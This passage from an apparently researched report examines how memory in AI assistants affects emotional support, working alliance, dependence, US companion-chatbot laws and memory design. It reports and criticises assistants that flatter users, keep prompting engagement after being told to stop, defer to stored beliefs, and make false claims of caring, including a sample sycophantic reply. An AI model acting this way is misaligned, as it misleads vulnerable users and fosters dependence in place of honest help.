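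### Engagement without a duty of care

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, argue for limits. They interviewed 18 American adults who used general assistants for emotional support at least weekly. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and moved to personal matters without noticing. One participant could not pay $200 for a therapy session, and others did not want to burden their friends.

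The researchers' first objection is that companies benefit commercially when people keep using an assistant, while a person in distress may benefit from stopping. Therapy has gaps between sessions in which patients can think and practise, but participants complained that their assistants ended every reply with another question. When one participant told an assistant to stop, it still replied, promising not to bother her.

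They also object to treating an alliance with software as equivalent to one with a therapist. Professional codes require therapists to exercise clinical judgment and answer for it, and therapists must be able to challenge patterns that keep a patient unwell. A user may feel as much rapport with an assistant, but its maker has none of these obligations. On this view, a high score on an alliance questionnaire is a reason for concern, because it means that people trust the assistant as they would someone who owes them care.

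Consent is a further problem. Participants knew about the risks of dependence and flattery and carried on. Vecchione and colleagues think this shows how few alternatives they had, rather than that they accepted the risks. Companies can also change an assistant without asking its users. One man had spent months building a romantic companion on ChatGPT, and felt that OpenAI had "lobotomized" her when it withdrew GPT-4o. Several participants chose Claude for private matters because Anthropic said at the time that it did not link sessions, but Claude now has memory on by default for personal plans.

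Finally, the company holds the fullest record of what a user has confided and has few duties to that user. American medical privacy law doesn't cover these conversations, and courts can demand them. Vecchione and colleagues also cite OpenAI's account of an update it withdrew in April 2025 because the update flattered users too much. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not treated the flattery as a reason to block the launch. The researchers want companies to count flattery and patterns that foster dependence as safety failures, report incidents to state attorneys general and give outside researchers access to data.

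The interviews are good evidence that some users feel an assistant is trying to keep them talking, but weaker evidence of why it might do so. A closing question may come from a deliberate attempt to prolong use or from training that rewards offers of further help, and the researchers accept that some of these features emerge from training. The 18 participants were volunteers, and the researchers say they already considered existing rules inadequate. The study did not compare assistants with and without memory.

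The best reply to this position comes from the participants' circumstances. If assistants become more distant, the person who can't afford therapy loses some of the support she had and still can't afford therapy. Vecchione and colleagues recognise this, which is why they want to change the companies' duties instead of telling people to stop. But their proposals don't fully resolve the conflict. The man with the companion suffered because continuity ended. Limiting memory might have prevented his attachment, but once he was attached, it would have caused the same kind of loss.

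### Agreement without courting a bond

Bordin's division of alliance into goals, tasks and bond suggests a compromise. An assistant could use memory to keep track of goals and tasks but avoid saying that it cares, that it missed the user or that they have a special relationship. Users might still grow fond of it, but the designers wouldn't try to make them. Among CanRelax users, agreement on tasks and goals predicted lower distress but the bond did not, which gives this approach some support.

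Whether it can work depends partly on what makes people feel that they have a relationship with software. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) names three features common in close human relationships: interdependence, meaning that what each party does affects the other; irreplaceability, meaning that the relationship would not be the same with someone else; and continuity, meaning that past conversations influence later ones. Personalization can create an impression of all three. An assistant that knows the history of the quarrel continues an earlier conversation, adapts to the woman's answers and is hard to replace with one that knows nothing about her.

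In their view, whether the software feels anything hardly matters, because the user's perception gives the relationship its significance. This is a serious difficulty for designers who want to avoid creating a bond, because they can decide what the assistant says about itself but not how the user interprets being remembered.

However, the same essay gives a reason for optimism, which is that knowledge about a user is not enough to create closeness. Recommendation systems know a great deal about people's tastes, yet few people feel close to them. Kirk and colleagues draw on older research suggesting that people treat a technology socially when it gives social cues, such as greetings and jokes, and when it seems to speak for itself rather than just pass on messages. A designer could therefore keep the knowledge and remove many of the social cues, though not all, since fluent conversation is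 itself one.

The trials of Laura and of Kirk's steered model are mostly consistent with this. In both, a friendlier manner made people feel closer to the software, but it did not improve their agreement with Laura on goals or make Kirk's model seem more helpful.

Neither trial shows that people can do difficult personal work with an assistant they feel nothing for, and Bordin's view that sensitive tasks need trust suggests they might not be able to. In Kirk's trial, a friendlier manner made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, so people may confide almost as much in a reserved assistant. But the trial did not measure whether anyone did something hard, such as sending the letter to a sister. Vecchione and colleagues' interviews also show that a bond can grow out of practical help that nobody intended to be intimate. Designers can probably avoid encouraging a bond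 without making an assistant much less useful, but they can't guarantee that none will form.

Agreement on goals also has a weakness, because an assistant may change the user's goals. Kirk and colleagues argue that when someone talks to the same AI system for months, the conversations change what the person wants. In their view, this undermines the usual assumption in alignment research that people have their goals before they use a system and that those goals stay the same. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for the question of how a system should behave when it helps shape the preferences it is supposed to serve. That question includes how to weigh immediate against long-term well-being, protect people's autonomy, and leave room for their relationships with other people.

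Suppose the woman's goal in September is to be on speaking terms with her sister. After sixty evenings of sympathy from the assistant, she says she wants to accept the break and move on. If the assistant now helps her do that, she would give it the highest rating for agreement on goals. But its sympathy may have helped change her mind, though she may also have thought it over and reached a sound decision. An assistant with a record of her earlier goal could ask what had changed, which a sympathetic listener who had forgotten that goal would be less able to do, but the record wouldn't settle which goal the assistant should serve.

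### Companion laws in New York and California

American states have so far regulated what chatbots do in conversation more than what they remember. By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of law on the safety of consumer chatbots, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Three laws from New York and California differ in how they treat memory.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover general assistants? | How it treats memory |
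|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (Article 47) | In force | Doubtful for those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | Part of the definition of a companion |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Probably, if they can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Not named, but a lasting relationship is part of the definition |
| New York's law for minors (Article 48) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, on a plain reading | Bars the use of older personal information with minors and users of unchecked age |

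New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize conversations and encourage continued use, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these three criteria with "and", so a chatbot without memory appears to fall outside the law, however affectionate it is. WSHU (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul also linked memory to engagement when the law took effect, saying that companions are designed to keep users engaged because they store users' preferences.

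The exclusion for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help leaves it unclear whether the law covers general assistants. A company could say that it sells a work tool, but Mondaq's legal commentary *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads the definition as including chatbots that act as companions even if nobody designed them to. That reading fits how people use assistants better than it fits the definition's words "designed to simulate".

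Whether a system has memory helps determine whether the law covers it, but the law's main duties do not restrict memory. Operators must have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm (Counsel Stack, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2026). They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of a conversation (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the conversation continues (Counsel Stack, *Notifications*, 2026). Vecchione and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such notices prevent dependence, since their participants, including the man who was in love with the software, already knew that it was not human.

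California's SB 243 classifies chatbots by what they can do. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining "a relationship across multiple interactions". Bots used only for customer service are exempt. For chatbots without an exemption, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that their purpose doesn't decide whether the law applies. A general assistant with memory could therefore count as a companion in California even if its maker advertises it for spreadsheet work. The law doesn't mention stored information, but sustaining a relationship would be hard for an assistant that forgets everything.

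The duties resemble New York's but include more protections for children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists protocols on suicide and self-harm, reminders to minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material.

In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. OpenAI supported the law, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

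### New York's twelve-hour rule

New York's law for minors, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, restricts memory directly. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, several of which amount to relationship-seeking behaviour. A chatbot may not flatter a minor or suggest that it has human emotions, that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or that its answers are personal opinions. It also may not use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any earlier session.

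The definition covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, which describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. There is again an exemption for efficiency, research and technical help, but only for chatbots that can't respond on other subjects, so it wouldn't protect general assistants. No court has ruled on this, and Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no regulation that settles it. The bill gives 1 January as the starting date, though the site also mentions a news report that gave June 2027.

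The law also affects adults, because a company may offer the listed features only after it has established by an approved method that a user is not a minor. An adult's own word is not enough. Companies must offer at least two methods, including one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous. Until an adult in New York has passed such a check, a company could break the law if its assistant remembers a divorce or an illness from last week. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

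For minors, the rule prevents memory from supporting both the work and the bond. If the woman with the sleep diary were 16, her assistant could not use what she had said last week about waking at three, and probably not what she had said about the quarrel. It would also have to ask about coffee again. A mental health program for teenagers could keep only a small part of Jewell's framework, mainly the state-responsive memory of the present conversation, and it could not describe itself as the user's coach.

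The effect on safety may be more serious. A girl might tell an assistant on Monday that she wants to hurt herself, then open a new conversation on Tuesday about an exam. The law, read literally, has no exception that would let the assistant take Monday's conversation into account. The companion law's protocols would still require it to respond if she mentioned self-harm again. But people in danger don't always mention it twice, and in simulations by Min and colleagues, even an assistant that could remember often failed to follow up. The attorney general can issue rules under the law and might clarify this point.

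Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, but the law's list of unsafe features refers to using such information, not keeping it. A company could apparently keep storing what a teenager confides as long as its chatbot didn't use it. The restriction would then reduce the impression of a relationship but do little for privacy.

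The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), as introduced in January, shows why memory is on the list. It treated the use of older personal information as one of several ways to "simulate companionship", along with posing as a friend and even using the word "I". The final text drops the ban on "I" and lists memory separately. Kirk's trial, which included only adults, supports the bans on claimed feelings and relationships better than the ban on memory, because the assistant's manner affected attachment much more than its memory did. A legislature that wanted to prevent attachment but preserve useful help could have restricted the assistant's manner and allowed memory for purposes the user chose.

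It would still have had to define those purposes. The law doesn't define a matter "personal to the user", which could be a family quarrel or a favourite football team. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, ABC News, 2026). A cautious company may respond by turning off memory for every user whose age it hasn't checked.

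## Design choices for what is stored, when it is used and how it ends

Companies that keep memory on must decide what the assistant stores, when it mentions a memory, what users can change, and what happens when the service ends. Researchers have tested many of these options on models and a few on small groups of people. Hardly any of these studies followed users long enough to learn whether they were better off, so most design advice is still inference.

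### What to store

To support an alliance, an assistant needs to remember the user's goals, the steps they have agreed on and any corrections. Goals are convenient to store because they rarely change. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, treats them as more stable than other memories and uses them to check later behaviour, such as whether a user's expenses have exceeded a budget.

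Moods go out of date much faster. In the crisis simulations by Min and colleagues, about 42% of the advice given to anxious users who were ready for next steps still belonged to an earlier stage of recovery. The figure was 26% after suicidal thoughts and 19% after self-harm. The assistant's memories were dated, so dates alone are evidently not enough to keep an assistant from treating someone as if they were still in crisis. The simulations did not test whether removing old moods from memory would help.

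People also regret sharing some kinds of information. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the incidents into 15 categories, including some that privacy law already specially protects, such as health and religion, and some that it usually doesn't, such as loneliness and shame, low self-esteem, and tensions with friends or colleagues. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so the incidents are not evidence of how common this is.

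Some designers set strict rules for what may enter memory. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, adds a statement to the user's profile only if the user explicitly gives a lasting fact or asks the assistant to remember it. It would add "I usually spend forty dollars" to the profile but keep "only sixty tonight" with that evening's task. The extraction rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark, forbid storing the assistant's speculation or anything it said to match the user's mood. If a user asks whether a shoe is broken, the software must not record that it is.

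Other researchers want assistants to infer more. *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional support, lists inferring a user's traits and states among five core abilities. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) goes further with MindMem, a memory system for fictional characters that stores the mental states of the character and the user, and the state of their relationship. MindMem beat the best competing system by 24 percentage points at applying memories that a situation only hinted at, but the test did not measure whether anyone benefited from talking to the characters.

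A sensible default would be to keep goals, agreed steps and corrections, let moods expire unless the user wants to track them, and store guesses about the user only after the user has confirmed them. An assistant that stores no moods can't notice that a user has sounded hopeless for three weeks, but storing every mood and guess may lead it to mistake a bad month for a lasting trait. Most of this is inference, but keeping corrections has some experimental support, because including the assistant's side of the conversation roughly halved sycophancy on moral questions in tests by Bensal and colleagues.

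### A stated profile or a record of conversations

Designers can ask users to describe themselves or let the software pick out information as they talk. ChatGPT mostly does the latter. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that about 95% happened without a command from the user, close to the 96% that Dash and colleagues found in a different set of histories. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's assurance that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Users can delete memories they don't like, but only after ChatGPT has stored them.

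Whether an assistant stores a questionnaire profile or summaries of past conversations seems to make little difference to its bond with users, at least at first. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, people felt about equally close to models with either kind of memory. Meta's researchers found that a one-paragraph profile made models agree too readily, so relying on a stated profile doesn't prevent sycophancy.

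The stronger reasons for choosing between a profile that users write and a record of their conversations are accuracy and consent. Users know what is in a profile they wrote, but they may forget to update it. A record of conversations stays current and can show that a user kept a sleep diary for four days, but it also includes things people said in anger. A designer could ask users to state their goals and let the software record progress towards them. That division is plausible but has not been tested.

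### Too much personalization

An accurate memory can still make an answer worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of over-personalization: bringing in irrelevant memories, agreeing too readily, and using the same memory repeatedly. In one of its examples, a user who often talks about cooking asks how two web protocols differ, a question to which food is irrelevant.

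The benchmark has 1,700 questions based on long dialogues with 20 users. Models with memory scored 26% to 61% lower than the same models without it. The simplest memory system, which only looked up related passages, usually lowered scores the least. After adjusting for length, models gave memories more than twice as much attention (the weight a model gives to different parts of its input) as the user's question.

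Part of the fall in scores is automatic, because a model with no information about a user's cooking can't mention it. The comparison between memory systems is more informative, and so are the attempted remedies. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model answered. The most effective raised benchmark scores by up to 20% but often made the assistant worse at recalling facts about the user, by up to 8.5%.

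*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off more starkly. It tests whether models let memories from one part of a user's life leak into another, defer to the user's stored beliefs, and use memories that are needed. It also tests two filters. One admits only memories similar in meaning to the question, and the other has a second model choose the memories.

| Average failure rate | No filter | Strict similarity filter | Second model chooses |
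|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant memory affects the answer | 50% | 0% | 31% |
| Answer defers to a stored belief | 88% | 14% | almost unchanged |
| Answer misses a useful memory | about 20% | 97% | 27% |

The strict filter prevented most of the harm but also removed nearly all of the benefit. Ordinary users would see much lower rates than these, because the researchers searched for situations in which models fail and, for the first two rows, counted a failure if any of three answers was bad. But the pattern explains why similarity is a poor guide to usefulness. For example, a user's allergy may matter to a question about a birthday party that never mentions food. Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance by instructing models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts.

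### The Reconsider procedure

Whether a memory is welcome depends on more than its relevance. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. Six interviews were exploratory, and the other eight were about times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or brought it up unasked.

One user was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was all right, because she had been low two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder that she avoided cold ones. Users also disliked fixed labels, such as "introverted", and companions that returned to a painful subject they had tried to leave. But they were disappointed when a companion ignored what they had told it. One liked it when a companion asked whether some jasmine from an earlier conversation was dry yet, because the question carried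 on something they had been doing together and made no show of remembering. (The interviews don't say how common such wishes are, and most of these people used AI for role play or daily companionship.)

Guo and colleagues used the complaints to write Reconsider, a set of instructions that a model follows before it replies. The model treats every stored memory as a candidate for use and applies five checks in order. The right-hand column shows the checks applied to the woman who sleeps badly.

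| Check | What the model asks | Her case |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is this, and is it still true? | She may have gone back to evening coffee |
| Boundary and permission | Has the user closed the subject or asked for a say first? | She may have said she doesn't want to discuss her father |
| Marginal value | Would the reply be worse without it? | Without it, the assistant would suggest giving up coffee again |
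| Present justification | Why mention it now? | A question about a recipe is no occasion to bring up her letter |
| Scope | How much does the memory really support? | Stopping one diary doesn't mean she gives up easily |

The assistant excludes any memory that is out of date or off limits, however useful it might be. It can ignore a remaining memory, let it shape the reply silently, mention it, or ask permission first. A request for permission must be easy to decline and must not reveal the memory. For example, if a user once mentioned a letter when talking about her sister, the assistant could ask whether she would like to return to something she said about her sister, without mentioning the letter. The aim is to use only as many memories as the assistant needs to take the current message seriously.

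All the memories remain in the model's input, so Reconsider can't guarantee that a forbidden one won't influence the answer. A company that promises to keep a subject out of an answer would have to remove memories about that subject before the model reads the input.

### What two AI judges preferred

To test Reconsider, the researchers wrote 80 situations based on the eight later interviews. Five models answered each situation twice, once with the full procedure and once with a few brief rules. This gave 400 pairs of replies. Two other models, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, judged the pairs without being told which reply came from the full procedure.

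GPT-6 Pro rated Reconsider better in 37% of pairs, the brief rules better in 21%, and the rest equal. Fable 5.1 rated Reconsider better in 51% and the brief rules better in 28%. Reconsider's advantage was clearest for replies by DeepSeek and Gemini, and uncertain for those by GPT and Claude.

In one situation, a user had just finished an exam and wanted to celebrate. Under the brief rules, the model suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought them up again. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal or a film. But caution made the answer worse in another situation, where a user couldn't sleep because of "that thing" and the record contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease. Under the brief rules, the model offered both as possibilities. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't tell what the user meant and mentioned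 neither.

There are good reasons not to rely on the judges' overall verdict. They gave the same answer for only 220 of the 400 pairs. When both picked a winner, they disagreed on 51% of the pairs written by GPT and 28% of the others. In a separate rating task, each judge gave relatively higher scores to models from its own company. Reconsider's replies were also 21% shorter on average, and the judges may have preferred them only for their style.

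A follow-up experiment also suggests that much of Reconsider's original gain may have come from general advice on good conversation, which its instructions include alongside the rules about memory. The researchers removed only the memory rules and compared the two versions on DeepSeek and Claude. One judge, GPT-6 Pro, preferred the full version 55 times and the reduced one 46 times, and the other, Fable 5.1, preferred the full version 70 times and the reduced one 58 times. If the judges had picked winners at random, gaps this large would appear about a third of the time or more. The full version led by 5 to 8 points, whereas Reconsider's original lead on the same two models averaged about 20.

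The five checks are still useful questions for a designer because each one addresses a complaint from a real user. It is not yet known whether users prefer the resulting replies, because the planned test with people has not taken place.

### Manner

An assistant can mention a memory without implying that it has a life between conversations. "Last week you planned to write down when you woke up. Did you?" draws only on the record, while "I've been wondering how you slept" describes an experience the assistant didn't have. A designer could allow only mentions that stay within the record. Kirk's trial supports this indirectly, because attachment depended much more on the assistant's manner than on its memory.

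Plain wording won't remove the bond entirely. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), one participant said, "I feel like I'm being heard because the chatbot has access to a backstory." Another thought anonymity would make it easier to open up, but recognized that an anonymous chatbot would know nothing about her situation. An assistant can also be too reserved. If it responds impersonally to an account of a family quarrel, some people will stop before they reach the important part.

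Using a memory without mentioning it is the most discreet option when a vegetarian wants a recipe, but it is riskier when the memory changes important advice. If an assistant never suggests therapy because a user once said money was tight, the user can't correct it without knowing the reason. Designers could therefore adopt a rule, also an inference, that permits silent use for minor preferences but requires the assistant to mention a memory that rules out a serious option.

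### Disagreement

An assistant that remembers a user's goals can disagree by pointing to something the user wants, while one without memory can only offer its own opinion. Suppose a user has told the assistant that she hopes to be on speaking terms with her sister again, and later drafts an angry message to her. The assistant can remind her of that hope and ask whether the message would help. She is then weighing two of her own wishes, which is closer to the negotiation that makes a good alliance than flattery or a lecture would be.

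The same technique can easily become nagging, as it did for the person who wanted an iced drink. Under Reconsider, a clear new choice overrides an old record only for what that choice covers, so one iced drink doesn't cancel a general preference, nor does one angry evening cancel a wish for peace. The assistant could ask once whether the goal has changed and then accept the answer. Asking gives the user some protection against a decision made on a bad night, and accepting her answer leaves her free to change her goal from September.

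Storing goals separately from opinions would also help. The stored goal "wants to be on speaking terms with her sister" gives the assistant a reason to question an angry message to the sister, which the stored opinion "thinks her sister is selfish" would give it a reason to approve. No study here measured whether people reminded of their goals act on them. In tests by Kelley and Riedl, a model that argued for a user's long-term goal gave in more often as the conversation went on.

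### Control over memories

Most assistants have a page where users can view and delete memories, but people may not look for it. When Xu and colleagues asked 15 people to deal with something they didn't want remembered, only three found the page. Seven asked the AI to forget, and two deleted the conversation. Deleting a conversation may not be enough. When OpenAI first announced ChatGPT's memory feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it warned that deleting a chat didn't erase the memories taken from it.

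The researchers built an alternative called FENCE. Users choose from the 15 categories once, and the software keeps any conversation in those categories out of memory. The conversation disappears after 24 hours by default, but users can extend this to three days or a week. They can also keep the conversation in their history but out of memory, or let the assistant remember it.

The 15 participants used FENCE and an ordinary memory page for the same task. On five-point scales, their median rating for understanding what the system remembered rose from 3.5 to 4.5 with FENCE, and trust rose from 3 to 4. FENCE didn't significantly reduce mental effort. These are first impressions from an hour with invented disclosures, but they suggest that people prefer setting a rule in advance to cleaning up stored memories afterwards.

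Such rules keep a lot of useful information out of memory. All 15 categories start switched on, so the assistant would not remember the woman's sleep, her sister or her low moods, which are what she most needs help with. The model that FENCE runs on the user's own computer also makes mistakes. It found 82% of the category labels that applied to a set of test messages, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. One participant objected that a single sensitive remark could exclude a chat containing months of unrelated work.

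Commercial assistants offer several other controls:

- Pausing and resetting. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, users can pause Claude's memory, which keeps existing memories but stops their use, or reset it, which deletes them for good.
- Notices. If a user allows Claude to save sensitive topics, Anthropic has it show a notice each time it does so. Some facts, such as criminal history and immigration status, stay out of memory regardless.
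- Separate spaces. Each project in Claude has its own memory, as Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* explains, and OpenAI offers a similar option for ChatGPT.
- Temporary chats. These used to be free of memory, but Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported in August that they can now draw on saved memories if the user wants. OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ* says that users can't change this choice once the chat has begun.

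Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. This could help someone who mentioned suicide yesterday and asks an innocent-sounding question today. A company that makes this exception should tell users, before they start typing, that the setting doesn't turn memory off completely.

Separate spaces are a promising way to prevent leakage, since the assistant can't bring up a divorce in a work project that has no record of it. But they hide useful connections. The woman's assistant might not notice that she sleeps worst before deadlines if she discusses her job and her sleep in different projects.

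Stored moods could expire after days, tasks when the user finishes them, and goals only when the user changes them, though nobody has tested such a schedule. One person interviewed about Reconsider said "one week is enough" for a passing mood, but a week is far too short for a goal such as repairing a family relationship. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of an AI companion over time, found that participants had trouble making corrections last. It recommends letting users edit entries and mark events as completed.

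More control doesn't appear to deter users. In the study of privacy controls, adding a memory switch hardly changed how helpful people expected an emotional-support chatbot to be, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

### When an assistant changes or disappears

A company can change an assistant overnight, without the planned last session that a therapist can offer a patient. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly (2026) gives a name to the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when a mental health program ends or gets much worse. Kelly distinguishes changes that developers planned from those they didn't, and changes that users heard about in advance from those that surprised them. A company may plan a new model for months and still leave its users feeling that they suddenly lost someone.

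Kelly also distinguishes losing access from what Kelly calls "zombie AI", a program that is still available but no longer behaves as it did. Replika and GPT-4o users complained about the latter. Since they mourned the program's familiar manner more than lost memories, transferring the stored memories to a new model would probably not have consoled them. Advance notice and a period when both models are available might help more.

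For a planned ending, Kelly recommends telling users at the outset that the service may end, repeating the warning as the date approaches, and tapering the support. The program guides the user closely at first, then gives less guidance while teaching skills for coping alone. If there is no time for this, the program should at least explain why it is closing, acknowledge that distress is a normal reaction, and review what the user has achieved. Users at high risk should have a longer transition and, where possible, contact with a person.

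Kelly suggests that users should be able to take away their conversations and a short summary of their goals, skills, progress and crisis plan. A record kept for the work is well suited to this, because a doctor can use a list of the nights when the woman woke at three but has little use for a note that she feels close to her assistant. Users also need an option to delete everything, and a company could offer the summary before deleting anything.

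Kelly's most debatable suggestion is that keeping access to a program may be better than even the best-planned ending. A patient might finish regular therapy but keep using the program, which could alert the therapist to signs of relapse. The case for continued access is strongest where people have no other care. The trial of the exercise coach Laura also offers some support, since people became less active once the program stopped.

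But the drop could equally mean that the program should have taught people to manage without it. Continued access also removes the point at which people find out whether they can cope alone, and it gives companies a respectable reason to keep users indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be for the program to contact users less often but remain available. Kelly acknowledges that the framework has not yet been validated, so tapering, closing messages and continued access all remain proposals. Another worry is that announcing an end date would weaken the alliance. Kelly responds that time-limited therapies have lower dropout rates than open-ended ones, though that finding comes from human therapists.

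### One message under three policies

The woman opens her assistant for the tenth time and writes that she slept badly and her sister still hasn't replied.

An assistant with no memory might answer: "I'm sorry. That sounds like a difficult night. How long have you been sleeping badly? A regular bedtime and less coffee in the evening help many people. What happened between you and your sister?"

With memory for the work, the assistant might write: "I'm sorry you had another bad night. Are you still waking at about three? After this many weeks it's worth seeing a doctor, and it would help to note the times you wake, even if you don't restart the full diary. You said you wanted to be on speaking terms with your sister. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell why she's silent. Would you like to look at your letter again, or leave it for tonight?"

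If the assistant used memory to strengthen its bond with the user, it might write: "Oh no, not again. I've been thinking about you since last night. You've been worrying about your father and waking at three since September, and she can't even answer a message. You deserve so much better. I'm glad you came back to me."

The last reply uses true memories, and she might well feel most understood by it, as people did with the sycophantic AI in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. But it doesn't suggest anything she could do about her sleep, and it makes the letter less likely to be sent. Its claims that it thought about her and is glad are false, or at least nothing in the record supports them.

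The reply for the work handles her memories in several of the ways Reconsider allows. It uses the memory of the failed coffee experiment without mentioning it, by leaving out that advice. It mentions the diary and the letter, and leaves out her father because he isn't relevant. It could still be the wrong reply, because it offers a doctor, a note and a letter to someone who may only want to complain for five minutes. In the simulations by Min and colleagues, users who were stuck received the most premature advice. A shorter version would ask whether she wants help tonight or just wants to talk.

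The reply without memory wastes her time, but it can't repeat an outdated fact or take her side because of nine earlier complaints. Someone who wants to start afresh might prefer it. No trial here compared these three policies directly. Kirk's trial came closest because it varied memory and manner separately, but it didn't organise memory around users' goals.

### Therapy tools, companions and general assistants

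The right policy also depends on what people have signed up for. The table gives reasonable defaults and the support for each.

| Choice | Therapy tool | Companion | General assistant | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Goals, exercises and regular symptom scores | Shared stories and tastes | Preferences, projects and goals the user states | Inference |
| Mentioning memories | At agreed check-ins and after a crisis | To continue something the user enjoys | When the answer would be worse without it | Tests on models, with AI judges |
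| Manner | Warm, with no claim to miss the patient | Affectionate within an open fiction, with no guilt about leaving | Friendly and plain | Trials show that manner affects attachment; these exact rules are untested |
| Control | Patient and clinician can both correct the record | Separate spaces for the story and real life | Standing exclusions and memory-free chats | Standing exclusions tested with 15 people; the rest is inference |
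| Ending | Review, tapering and handover to a person | Notice before the character changes | Export and complete deletion | Proposals without trials |

The case for remembering moods and symptoms is strongest for therapy tools, because tracking them is part of the treatment. Such a tool also needs someone qualified to act on what it records. A clinic can't simply switch on a general assistant's memory for this purpose. In ChatGPT's version for healthcare, the improved memory is off by default, and OpenAI says staff shouldn't enter protected health information when using this feature.

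People choose an AI companion because they want a bond, so a rule against any memory that strengthens that bond would defeat the product's purpose. The developer can still avoid using memory to make users feel guilty for logging off or to criticise their friends.

General assistants are the hardest case, because a person who came for help with a spreadsheet may be talking about a divorce a month later without having chosen a therapy tool or a companion. The assistant could keep only a simple count of topics and leave such troubles out of memory until the user has returned to the same one several times. It could then ask whether she wants help keeping track of it, what she hopes will change, and whether to store it in a separate space. These questions might feel clumsy to a user who only wanted sympathy, but they would give her the chance to agree on a goal, which therapists and patients do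 in their first sessions and users of general assistants seldom do.

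## How to test a memory-enabled assistant for alliance and dependence

To find out how a memory policy affects users, a developer has to measure the user's bond with the assistant separately from the work they do together, and also look at the rest of the user's life and how the user manages without the assistant. Satisfaction scores and visit counts can't show the policy's effect, because a satisfied user who returns every evening may be getting better or may be stuck.

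### Measures that tell alliance from dependence

The Working Alliance Inventory is useful if researchers report its three parts separately. A single total can hide the combination of a strong bond and little agreement about the work. Among CanRelax users, bond scores were the highest of the three but predicted the least.

Separation distress is harder to interpret, because people are also sad to lose something that helped them. Weekly ratings of how much users like the assistant and how much they want to use it make the distress easier to interpret. If users want the assistant more while liking it less, that is more concerning than simple fondness.

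Researchers should also ask how much time people spend with others and how satisfying they find it, since either can change without the other. Measuring mood alone is not enough, because it can improve while offline relationships suffer, as in the research Petrova (2026) reports on in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*.

To test whether users can manage alone, researchers can give them a task to do without the assistant. For example, a user who sleeps badly could plan what to do on her next bad night, at the start of the study and again after six months. She should also write down her goals before the first conversation, somewhere the assistant can't change them. If she later gives up on a goal involving her sister, researchers can compare the original goal with the new one.

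Hours of use don't belong on this list. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use can be using AI for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central part of how they manage their emotions.

The scores below are invented. They show how two products with the same bond score could differ on everything else after six months.

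| Invented scores | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Bond (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Agreement on goals (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Agreement on tasks (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Sadness when conversations end (0 to 100) | 14 | 37 |
| Change in liking (points out of 100) | +1 | −8 |
| Change in wanting (points out of 100) | −2 | +12 |
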